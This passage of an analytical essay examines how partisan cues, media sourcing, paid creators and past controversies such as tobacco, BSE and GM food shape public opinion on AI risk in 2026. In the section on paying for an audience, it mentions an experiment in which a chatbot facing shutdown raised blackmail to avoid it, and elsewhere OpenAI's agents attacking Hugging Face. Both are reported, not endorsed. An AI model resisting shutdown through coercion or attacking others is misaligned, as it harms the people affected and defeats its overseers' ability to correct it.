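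The model's main weakness is that voters also influence politicians, who read polls before they speak. Saunders argues in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* that AI will become whatever kind of issue leaders make it if they drive opinion, but that if voters sort themselves by ideology, opinion on AI will divide along their existing commitments, whoever runs the parties. The study described in PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* suggests a mixture of the two, in which people fit AI into their existing views on matters such as unions and free markets, and politicians can then exploit the divisions.

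### Frames, cues and backlash

A frame's effect on opinion can depend on its source. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, James Druckman (2001) had people read an article about whether to allow a Ku Klux Klan rally. The article stressed either free speech or public safety, and it carried the name of either *The New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The choice of frame changed opinions only when the article carried the *Times* name. A second experiment, on government aid to the poor, had a similar result with the retired general Colin Powell and the talk show host Jerry Springer as the sources.

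Druckman concluded that people treat a frame as advice about what matters, so they want it from someone knowledgeable and trustworthy. If he is right, Huang's suggestion that cybersecurity firms profit from the panic over AI will do little to persuade listeners who think he has his own sales to protect. Few speakers on AI differ in credibility as much as Powell and Springer did. But in a divided country, half the audience can find a politician as credible as Powell while the other half finds the same politician no more credible than Springer.

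A political cue can also push people away from a position. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, examined decades of American news coverage of climate change. Messages from Democratic politicians were more common in the coverage than messages from Republicans, and over time Republican voters' doubt about global warming tended to follow the Democratic messages. Many Republicans may have decided what to think about the climate by noticing which party cared about it. The order of the two trends can't prove that one caused the other. But if Merkley and Stecula are right, a Democratic senator who champions AI safety could make some Republicans less likely to support it, even if every Republican leader stays silent.

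### What Trump said, and when

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares two surveys. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

Trump's "hoax" remarks came too late to explain this. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he made them in social media posts on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. YouGov had published its figures by 15 September. Trump's speech to the United Nations, in which he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, came on 22 September (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The figure for conservatives, on whom a Republican president's reassurance should have had the most effect, had also barely moved, so the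 change to explain is the 19-point rise among liberals.

Liberals may have turned against AI because Trump promoted it, the reverse of the pattern Merkley and Stecula found. The Washington Times (2026) reports an Axios Harris poll in which Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024. By May 2026, Democrats' views had become much less favourable and Republicans' views more favourable. The parties differed by only one point on Anthropic, which had been fighting the Trump administration. That fits the explanation, but so few Americans had an opinion of Anthropic that spring that the small gap may mean little.

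Liberals may also have followed their own leaders. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, appeared in a viral video about the threat of superhuman AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. If cues from either side caused the rise, Zaller's model predicts that it was largest among liberals who follow politics closely. The figures may also overstate how many people changed their minds, because some who called themselves moderates in 2023 may call themselves liberals now.

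Conservatives had been hearing both messages from Republican politicians. Toscano and Stone (2026) recount in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that Republican leaders twice failed to pass a measure to stop states from regulating AI. Republican senator Josh Hawley has said that AI is working against "the working man". Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by five public figures without saying who had made them. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement.

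| Speaker (hidden from respondents) | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI is installing a rich elite and undermining America | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
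| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Because the names were hidden, these results measure only the appeal of the messages. They suggest that a Republican who warns about AI starts with a more popular message than one who celebrates it. The survey was done for the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against the measure to block state laws, though the questions were meant to be neutral. Engagious also found that one narrative in favour of safety rules worked with both liberals and conservatives.

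State politicians have mostly not divided by party either. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for regulation in both parties, partly because AI was so new that legislators had no party cues to follow. The agreement could therefore be fragile. In his UN speech, Trump said that the people warning about AI were the same people who had warned about global warming. Republicans who already reject climate warnings can use that comparison to take a position on AI without learning about it.

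### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked about fear of AI repeatedly that September, but they worded their questions so differently that the results are easy to misread. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. A headline writer could accurately report 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on how many of these answers they combined.

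Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In early June, only 27% of 3,008 registered voters had called human extinction from AI likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Fear probably rose over the summer, after the Hugging Face incident, but these polls can't show by how much, because people can be very concerned about an outcome that is bad but unlikely, as a parent might be before a child's low-risk operation.

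| When | What respondents said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | Human extinction from AI is likely | 27% of registered voters |
| 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% (Harris voters 70%, Trump voters 60%) |
| 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
| Published 30 September | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
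| Published 8 October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The third row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and the last from Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

The gap between the parties is 10 points in the second row and 24 in the third, but the rows measure different things, so the gap may not have grown in the week after Trump's posts. The second row includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk of one particular disaster, while the third includes only people who gave a strong answer about AI's risks in general. The parties may differ more in how much they worry than in whether they worry at all.

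The Politico poll began the day before Trump's posts and ended the day after, so in principle it could show whether they had an immediate effect. If a third of the sample had voted for him and about 230 of them answered each day, concern among them would have to fall by about nine points between the first day and the last for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A one-word cue could easily have a smaller effect.

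Pew Research Center (2026) has repeated the same question since 2021, asking Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Nearly all the increase in concern came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026, although liberals had become much more worried about extinction over those three years. Pew's question is about daily life, and someone can be relaxed about AI in shops and offices but fear where it is heading.

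The public favored a more cautious approach to AI than the president did. In the Politico poll, 48% of adults and 44% of Trump voters preferred to pause development, while 31% of adults wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

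Support for slowing AI development weakens when a question mentions other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the respondents to Politico's other questions were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping a lead over countries such as China. This looks like a framing effect, because people may not think of the race with China as a reason against a pause unless the question raises it. It also helps explain why Trump, who denied the danger, added that America must not lose to China.

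About half of the respondents to Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. Many Americans evidently think the executives are sincere about the danger but still don't trust them. Trump's attack on Amodei is hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are marketing, because Trump asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. If the regulation would do that, Amodei was arguing against his own company's interests when he called for it.

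### How strong are party cues?

Experiments on other issues suggest that Trump's remarks will change fewer minds than their prominence implies. In a typical experiment, people read a sentence or two about a policy, and those who are told which party supports it move towards their own party's position. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, suspected that this exaggerates the effect, since real articles say more about the policy and are less clear about who stands where. He tested this with 70 real news articles, and most people barely changed their views after reading about the parties' positions. However, Trump's posts repeatedly called the danger a hoax, which is much closer to the blunt cues of the older experiments than to an ordinary news story.

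*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort* (2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while encouraging people to think harder did not. A voter who learns what a safety law would require of companies should therefore depend less on what Trump or Sanders says about it. Battiston and colleagues found that people know little about AI, so party cues could strongly influence their views on it.

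In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found in three experiments that people followed their party much less when they learned that it had taken its position because of lobbyists and donors. Both sides of the AI dispute are open to such suspicion about money. Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump have backed political groups that oppose strict rules, while donors who fear an AI catastrophe have funded much of the safety movement and were early investors in Anthropic.

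There is less direct evidence on AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more in favour of moderating what AI systems produce, which matches what politicians in those parties say. But people may have chosen those parties because they already held such values. A registered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to finish on 1 November 2026. Participants think about AI in terms of different parts of their identity and then divide $100 among four organisations, so it won't measure how a politician's statements affect people's views either. No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same claim about AI's dangers when it is attributed to Trump, Hawley or Sanders.

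### Whom journalists quote

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or projects. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government. Around 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

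Eight years later, the balance looks much the same. In CARMA's 2026 sample of news articles, chief executives outnumbered academics by about two to one among the leading commentators. Industry's share would presumably be higher if the count included engineers and spokespeople.

Company representatives get the most space to talk about AI, although the public trusts them least on the subject. This can happen even when journalists don't favour companies, because a product launch comes with a date, a press release and someone available for interview, whereas a professor's long-standing doubts about the product are not news on any particular day.

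Brennen and colleagues also found that right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and national security, and left-leaning ones more about ethical problems such as bias and privacy. Their readers would therefore have different ideas in mind when polled about AI, even if no politician had mentioned it.

Politicians influence which warnings the news covers. The political scientist Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that journalists tend to *index* their coverage, matching the range of views they report to the range they hear from people in power. On this account, a danger that neither party talks about gets little attention, even if many researchers worry about it. A dispute between a president and the head of the UN gets a great deal, so Trump's dismissal of the warnings probably helped to publicise them. But readers who first heard of them this way also learned which politicians were on each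 side. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, complained to Borenstein that Trump and the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, both "push people to pick a team". Hoffmann thought the useful argument was about which mechanisms would keep powerful AI systems under control.

### Whom legislators invite

Legislatures also choose whom to listen to, and early on they listened mainly to companies and computer scientists. In 2023 a US Senate subcommittee led by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal held three hearings on how to regulate AI.

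| Hearing | Company witnesses | Academic witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Gary Marcus |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| September 2023 | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia) | Woodrow Hartzog |

Five of the nine witnesses worked for companies and four were academics. None represented workers or consumers, although the senators were concerned about jobs and privacy. All but Hartzog, a law professor, could speak about the technology or the industry from the inside. This selection suits a hearing on AI's capabilities better than one on its effects on people.

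The subcommittee later heard from four witnesses in September 2024: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They knew how the companies worked and had less reason to protect them after leaving, though former insiders can hold grudges.

These hearings are only a small sample, and other committees have invited unions and civil rights groups. The UN Security Council showed a similar preference for executives when it prepared to discuss AI on 23 September 2026. The prominent speakers on its list included Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked Delangue's company, so he at least had reason to press OpenAI on its account of the attack.

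Party conflict may change who testifies before Congress, where the minority party can usually call its own witnesses. This power made little difference while Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wanted similar things. If the parties divide over AI safety, each will have a reason to find an expert who supports its position, and television viewers will see two scientists disagree even if most scientists agree.

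### Paying for an audience

Campaigners who can't rely on journalists or legislators have begun to pay online creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about novels. At least 60% of their posts during the programme had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

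Creators appeal to campaign groups because they have large audiences. The videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid a YouTube creator to make received 1.6 million. In Zaller's terms, creators help with reception, because they reach people who follow science videos or book recommendations but not politics. These people are therefore less likely to have learned which party they are supposed to agree with.

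However, view counts don't show whether a video changed anyone's mind, and competition for views can distort the warning. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot that faced being switched off raised the possibility of using blackmail to prevent it. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper. It then reached 10 million views, but far more people will have seen the word "murder" than learned what the experiment involved.

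Payment also gives viewers a reason to doubt a creator, though paid creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green's channel *SciShow* ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI that had 1.8 million views, but Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who know that a campaign group paid for an episode may discount it, much as Robison's participants discounted a party that had listened to its donors. Sacks encourages this doubt by blaming the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He has also started his own political fundraising group to influence the debate over AI.

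## Whose warnings were heeded in earlier disputes over technology?

People mostly heeded warnings once they could see an accident or count the victims, and seldom because of who gave them. This was roughly the pattern with nuclear power, tobacco and mad cow disease. With genetically modified (GM) food, many Europeans heeded the warning even though no victims appeared.

| | Nuclear power (US) | Tobacco (US) | Mad cow disease (UK) | GM food (Europe) |
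|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Campaigners, some engineers | Cancer researchers, later the Surgeon General | A few outside scientists | Environmental groups, a few scientists |
| Who reassured | Government, utilities, reactor makers | Cigarette companies | Ministers, meat industry | Seed companies, regulators, most scientists |
| The reassurers' stake | A new industry and the officials' own programme | Cigarette sales | Beef exports, public spending | Seed sales; for some scientists, research money |
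| Whom people believed | The reassurers at first, the warners more after 1979 | Divided in 1954, mostly the warners by 1969 | Mostly the ministers, until 1996 | Mostly the warners |
| What proved true | Serious accidents happened, but coal killed far more people | The warners were right | The disease did spread to people, but killed far fewer than some feared | No sign of harm to consumers' health |

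### Two reactor accidents

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". The commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, so its officials had a stake in the answer to any question about reactor safety.

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989) traced how American television news, news magazines, cartoonists and columnists had presented nuclear power since 1945. For the first two decades, nearly all of them framed it as technological progress. When some of the fuel in a reactor near Detroit melted in October 1966, the press paid little attention. By March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling, journalists had other frames available, including one in which the technology was out of its makers' control and one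 in which companies and regulators were accountable to nobody. *Time* ran the headline "Nuclear Nightmare" on its cover, as Big Think's *Going Nuclear* recounts, and reporters then found construction flaws and bad management at plants across the country.

The second accident was also much worse, so frames can't explain the whole difference in coverage. But the arguments against nuclear power predated the coverage. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* identifies four successive versions of these arguments over 34 years and finds that they went well beyond what the media reported.

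In February 1976, three engineers at General Electric, which built reactors, resigned in protest. They gave up good careers to say that nuclear power was unsafe, and they campaigned for a California ballot measure that would have restricted new plants. Voters rejected it in June by about two to one. The state legislature had just passed milder restrictions, which gave voters a reason to think the problem was being handled, but the insiders' knowledge and personal sacrifice evidently weren't enough to persuade them. The accident at Three Mile Island did more to change public opinion. In the mid-1970s clear majorities of Americans favoured building more plants, and within a few years of the accident most were opposed. Gamson and Modigliani did not conclude that news coverage alone caused this shift, since people also draw on experience and conversation.

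The accident damaged the nuclear industry's reputation more than the industry itself. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that American utilities were building or planning 191 reactors in September 1974 and had already delayed 57 of them by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had forecast. Lenders did much to limit reactor construction, as campaigners wanted, but mostly for their own financial reasons.

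Official estimates of the danger were too imprecise to help people much. According to Hansen and Tickner, the Rasmussen report of 1975 put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. With about 70 reactors running in the United States in 1979, that meant anywhere from one such accident every three and a half years to one every 360 years.

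Nobody has detected any deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 killed about 30 people within months and will probably kill thousands through cancer. Coal smoke has still killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has. People who warned of a serious accident were right, as were those who doubted Strauss's forecast about the price of nuclear electricity, but those who thought the country would be safer burning coal were wrong.

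### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954 a group of 14 American tobacco companies and trade associations published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, according to *TIRC Announced*. Recent experiments had produced tumours on mice painted with cigarette tar. The companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health, called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research. Company heads had planned the response with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* says the firm ran the new research committee from one floor below its offices.

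At least one of the companies already had reason to believe smoking was dangerous. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". Outsiders saw these papers only decades later, after a leak in 1994 and lawsuits that forced the companies to release millions of pages. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

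Most Americans had decided that the cigarette companies were wrong long before the documents showed that the companies had been dishonest. In 1954, about four in ten told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. That share rose to about seven in ten by 1969 and about nine in ten by 1999. *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, reproduces an undated trade report in which a cigarette distributor complained that people were believing the "wild statistical claims" of the health authorities.

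Independent researchers in Britain and the United States followed tens of thousands of smokers and non-smokers for years and recorded who died. In 1964 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General, the chief public health officer of the United States, reviewed the evidence and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The committee was very hard to dismiss as a group of campaigners, because the government had let the tobacco industry strike names off the list of possible members and had left out anyone who had already taken a public position. Several members also smoked.

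Medical standing alone might not have been enough for a warning to be heeded, because doctors did not all take the same side. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* lists the American Medical Association among the industry's allies. The companies also benefited from the decade of doubt. Americans smoked more cigarettes per adult in 1963 than in any year before or since. Filters and addiction help explain that peak, so it can't be attributed entirely to the Frank Statement.

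### "Perfectly safe"

British vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), in November 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture had to both protect consumers and promote farmers' interests. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, blame much of what followed on that double role. A senior official told colleagues in early 1988 that there was no evidence people could catch the disease, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

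By mid-1988 about 1,200 cattle had shown symptoms, and farmers had sold most of them for food. Destroying those animals and compensating the farmers would have cost about £1.5 million. Officials had recommended this in February, but their minister refused. He wanted to know where the savings to pay for it would come from, and he thought it would hurt exports. The policy changed only after an outside committee insisted that June.

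In May 1990 the British government's scientific advisers warned that nobody could justify saying beef carried no risk. On 7 June the agriculture minister, John Gummer, told Parliament there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". According to the BBC, he fed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press the same year. According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE*, the meat industry's marketing body exaggerated the safety of beef too, and its director-general sent government advisers a list of model answers.

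The best-known warnings came from people outside this circle. In 1990 Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, called for the slaughter of infected herds, and a parliamentary committee ridiculed him. An official inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that dissident scientists "tended to be treated with derision", as quoted by Just Food.

The ministers' account was discredited on 20 March 1996, when the government announced that ten young people had developed a new and fatal brain disease, probably caught from cattle. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concludes that ministers had not lied, because they sincerely thought the risk was remote. It also finds that officials did not hide the accumulating evidence, but never told the public that they now thought infection more likely. It gives this as a significant reason for people's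 "feeling of betrayal".

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think the inquiry was too lenient, particularly in finding that the ministry did not favour farmers over consumers. They quote an official who assured ministers in 1990 that the "most potentially inflammatory" passages had been removed from an expert document on beef. That is hard to reconcile with impartial advice. The official may have believed beef was safe and feared a panic, but that belief did little to protect people who ate it.

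Reassurance also weakened the precautions. Since late 1989, slaughterhouses had been required to remove the brain, spinal cord and other risky parts from cattle. Inspectors who made surprise visits in 1995 found 48% of them breaking the rules. A representative of the people enforcing the rules said they had received the message that there probably wasn't a problem anyway.

*The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* (Cleeland, 2018) counts 164 deaths in Britain from the human form of the disease and 4.4 million cattle slaughtered as a precaution. The dissidents were right that people could catch it, but some of the forecasts that followed the announcement were far too high. Time's *Chronology of a Crisis* cites a prediction that millions could die. The slaughterhouse rules, though badly enforced, may partly explain why the death toll was so much lower.

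### Safe food that people refused

The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe in autumn 1996, a few months after that announcement. British ministers had to tell shoppers that a new kind of food was safe, at a time when the public had very little trust in ministers' statements about food.

Monsanto, the American company that had developed the soya, tried to make the case itself with an advertising campaign in Britain in 1998. That autumn its own pollster, Stanley Greenberg, reported "an ongoing collapse of public support" in a memo that leaked to Greenpeace. The advertisements clearly didn't stop the collapse, though the memo can't show that they caused it. Supermarkets began taking GM ingredients out of their own brands, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004.

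The evidence did not support warnings that GM food was unsafe. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years, involving more than 500 independent groups, and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 the US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about eating GM food. Yet in a 2010 poll by Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, 59% of Europeans did not think GM food was safe for their own and their family's health.

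They hadn't stopped trusting scientists. In another Eurobarometer survey that year, people said whose information they would trust about a serious food risk.

| Source of information | Would trust it |
|---|---|
| Doctors and other health professionals | 84% |
| Consumer organisations | 76% |
| Scientists | 73% |
| Environmental groups | 71% |
| National governments | 47% |
| Food manufacturers | 35% |

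Scientists and environmental groups were trusted almost equally, so people could not use this general trust to decide which to follow when most scientists called GM food safe and the environmental groups did not. General trust does help explain why Monsanto was such a poor advocate for the true claim that GM food was safe.

People's opinions of a technology may also have shaped whom they trusted about it. Lynn Frewer, Joachim Scholderer and Lone Bredahl (2003) gave people in four European countries information about GM food and varied its source. The source made little difference to participants' attitudes. People who already disliked GM food distrusted the sources that favoured it, much as conservative Catholics came to trust Pope Francis less after his encyclical on the climate.

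### Data, allies and the price of listening

Internal documents came out too late to change many minds. Nine in ten Americans already accepted the link between smoking and cancer when the tobacco papers came out, and the Phillips inquiry into BSE opened the agriculture ministry's files after the deaths had begun. The documents did change the rules and the penalties. Britain moved responsibility for food safety from the ministry to a new Food Standards Agency, and American tobacco companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion.

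Allies mattered most when the evidence for a warning was thin. Greenpeace could not point to anyone whom GM soya had made ill, but once supermarkets competed to be free of it, shoppers no longer needed to form an opinion about it. The BSE dissidents had no similar ally in business until 1989, when the meat products and pet food industries began removing cattle offal from their products. The ministry then banned offal from human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that it did so partly because ministers did not want the industry to upstage them.

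How hard it was to act on a warning probably mattered at least as much as any of this. Shoppers lost little by refusing GM soya, since the early GM crops benefited farmers but tasted no better and saved shoppers little money. Smokers, by contrast, had to give up an addiction. Eradicating BSE in the 1980s might have meant slaughtering almost the whole British herd, at a cost of up to £15 billion. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* suggests that a lack of political will among governments mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

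Four cases are too few to separate the effects of this many causes. They are also not a fair sample, since people still talk about BSE and tobacco because the warnings came true.

### The warnings nobody remembers

Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are true, and governments ignore 90 of them at random. They will ignore about 18 true warnings and 72 false ones. Most of the ignored warnings will be wrong, but historians will write books about the 18 that were right, and readers of those books will conclude that ignoring warnings is reckless.

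*Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001, describes 14 dangers, including asbestos and BSE, but no false alarms. Its *Conclusions* state that governments ignored even "loud and late" warnings. The editors looked for false alarms but found none they thought strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. A second volume tried to fill this gap with a review by Hansen and Tickner, who collected and sorted 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms.

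| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | GM organisms, mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin |

Four out of 88 is 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The figure is low largely because they count a case only if a government regulated and later science showed with high confidence that the risk wasn't there. That definition suits a study of over-regulation, but a listener wants to know how often warnings are false. The claim that the measles vaccine caused autism, for example, was false whether or not any government acted on it.

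Adding the 11 unregulated alarms to the four gives 15 out of the 43 cases in those two groups and the "real risk" group, or 35%. That is a little too high, because at least one of the 11, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, did injure many women. If all 32 open cases also turned out to be harmless, the share would be 47 out of 75, or 63%. The share therefore ranges from 5% to 63%, depending on how the cases are counted. None of these figures is the error rate for warnings in general, because critics compiled the list by looking for mistakes.

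Cox (2007), reviewing an earlier version of the work in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that its criteria can label a risk "real" when nobody has demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. The Scientific Alliance, in a piece carried by Cambridge Network, objects that classing GM crops as undecided is closer to activism than to science. The objection is reasonable for eating GM crops, given the reviews of 2010 and 2016, but "GM organisms" also covers effects on wildlife. The Alliance also misreports the verdict on the measles vaccine as undecided. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

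The swine flu case shows that heeding a warning can hurt people too. In early 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the 1918 virus and fitted three popular theories about when the next epidemic was due. President Gerald Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, though several felt he had already decided. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times as common among the vaccinated as among the unvaccinated.

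Some warnings also end up looking false because people acted on them and prevented the harm. Programmers spent years repairing software that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the danger had been imaginary. The agency considered the millennium bug as a future case study, according to edie, but it would be hard to assess.

Even if most warnings are false, ignoring them all can be a bad policy, because acting early can cost far less than a disaster. Destroying the cattle that were visibly ill in 1987 and early 1988 would have cost about £1.5 million, while the government later expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis. If destroying them had prevented just 1% of that spending, or £42 million, it would have been worth the money as long as the chance of disaster was above about one in 28.

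### Crying wolf

False alarms make people respond less to later warnings, but the effect is smaller than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. In experiments the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984, people who were told to expect an electric shock and then told it was cancelled were less afraid the next time. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to treat roads against ice, using forecasts with different rates of false alarms. More false alarms made participants somewhat less willing to follow the advice. Reducing false alarms below a moderate level helped little, while telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions more.

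Results outside the laboratory are mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) interviewed coastal residents of South Carolina after two hurricanes in one summer had prompted evacuations and then struck elsewhere. Few said a false alarm had affected their next decision.

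A possible false alarm about AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics have cited the episode ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate.

A tornado warning expires within the hour, so people learn quickly whether it was false. Most warnings about AI have no deadline, and people may tire of them without ever learning whether they were wrong. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that giving a probability would help, although many people who hear of a 10% chance of disaster will forget the probability.

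### When the makers warn

In all four disputes, the people who made or promoted the product said it was safe. A listener who discounted those assurances would have judged tobacco and beef well, but GM food badly.

That rule is hard to apply to AI, because Amodei warns and Huang reassures, and both profit from AI. OpenAI has done both, describing GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor while Altman has warned for years about where the technology is heading. The tobacco comparison fits a seller's claim about a product already on sale, such as the one about Astra, much better than it fits warnings like Altman's.

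Cigarette makers' internal files showed that they took the danger of smoking more seriously than they said in public. Anthropic's files could show the same about a particular model. They could also create a new kind of scandal by showing that its staff are less worried than its chief executive.

Independent data will also be harder to get for AI. Epidemiologists could count lung cancers, and vets could count cattle. Researchers can count AI incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, but they have no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate its risk. The Rasmussen report faced a similar difficulty with accidents that had hardly ever happened, and its estimate spanned a factor of a hundred.

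A closer precedent comes from genetics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, including some they had planned themselves. Researchers complied, and the following February a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. The US government issued guidelines in 1976. Some had feared that a dangerous microbe would escape, but none did, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years. The parallel with AI is limited, though, because Berg's group had no shareholders, the field was small, and most of its laboratories depended on public money that a government could withhold from anyone who continued the experiments.
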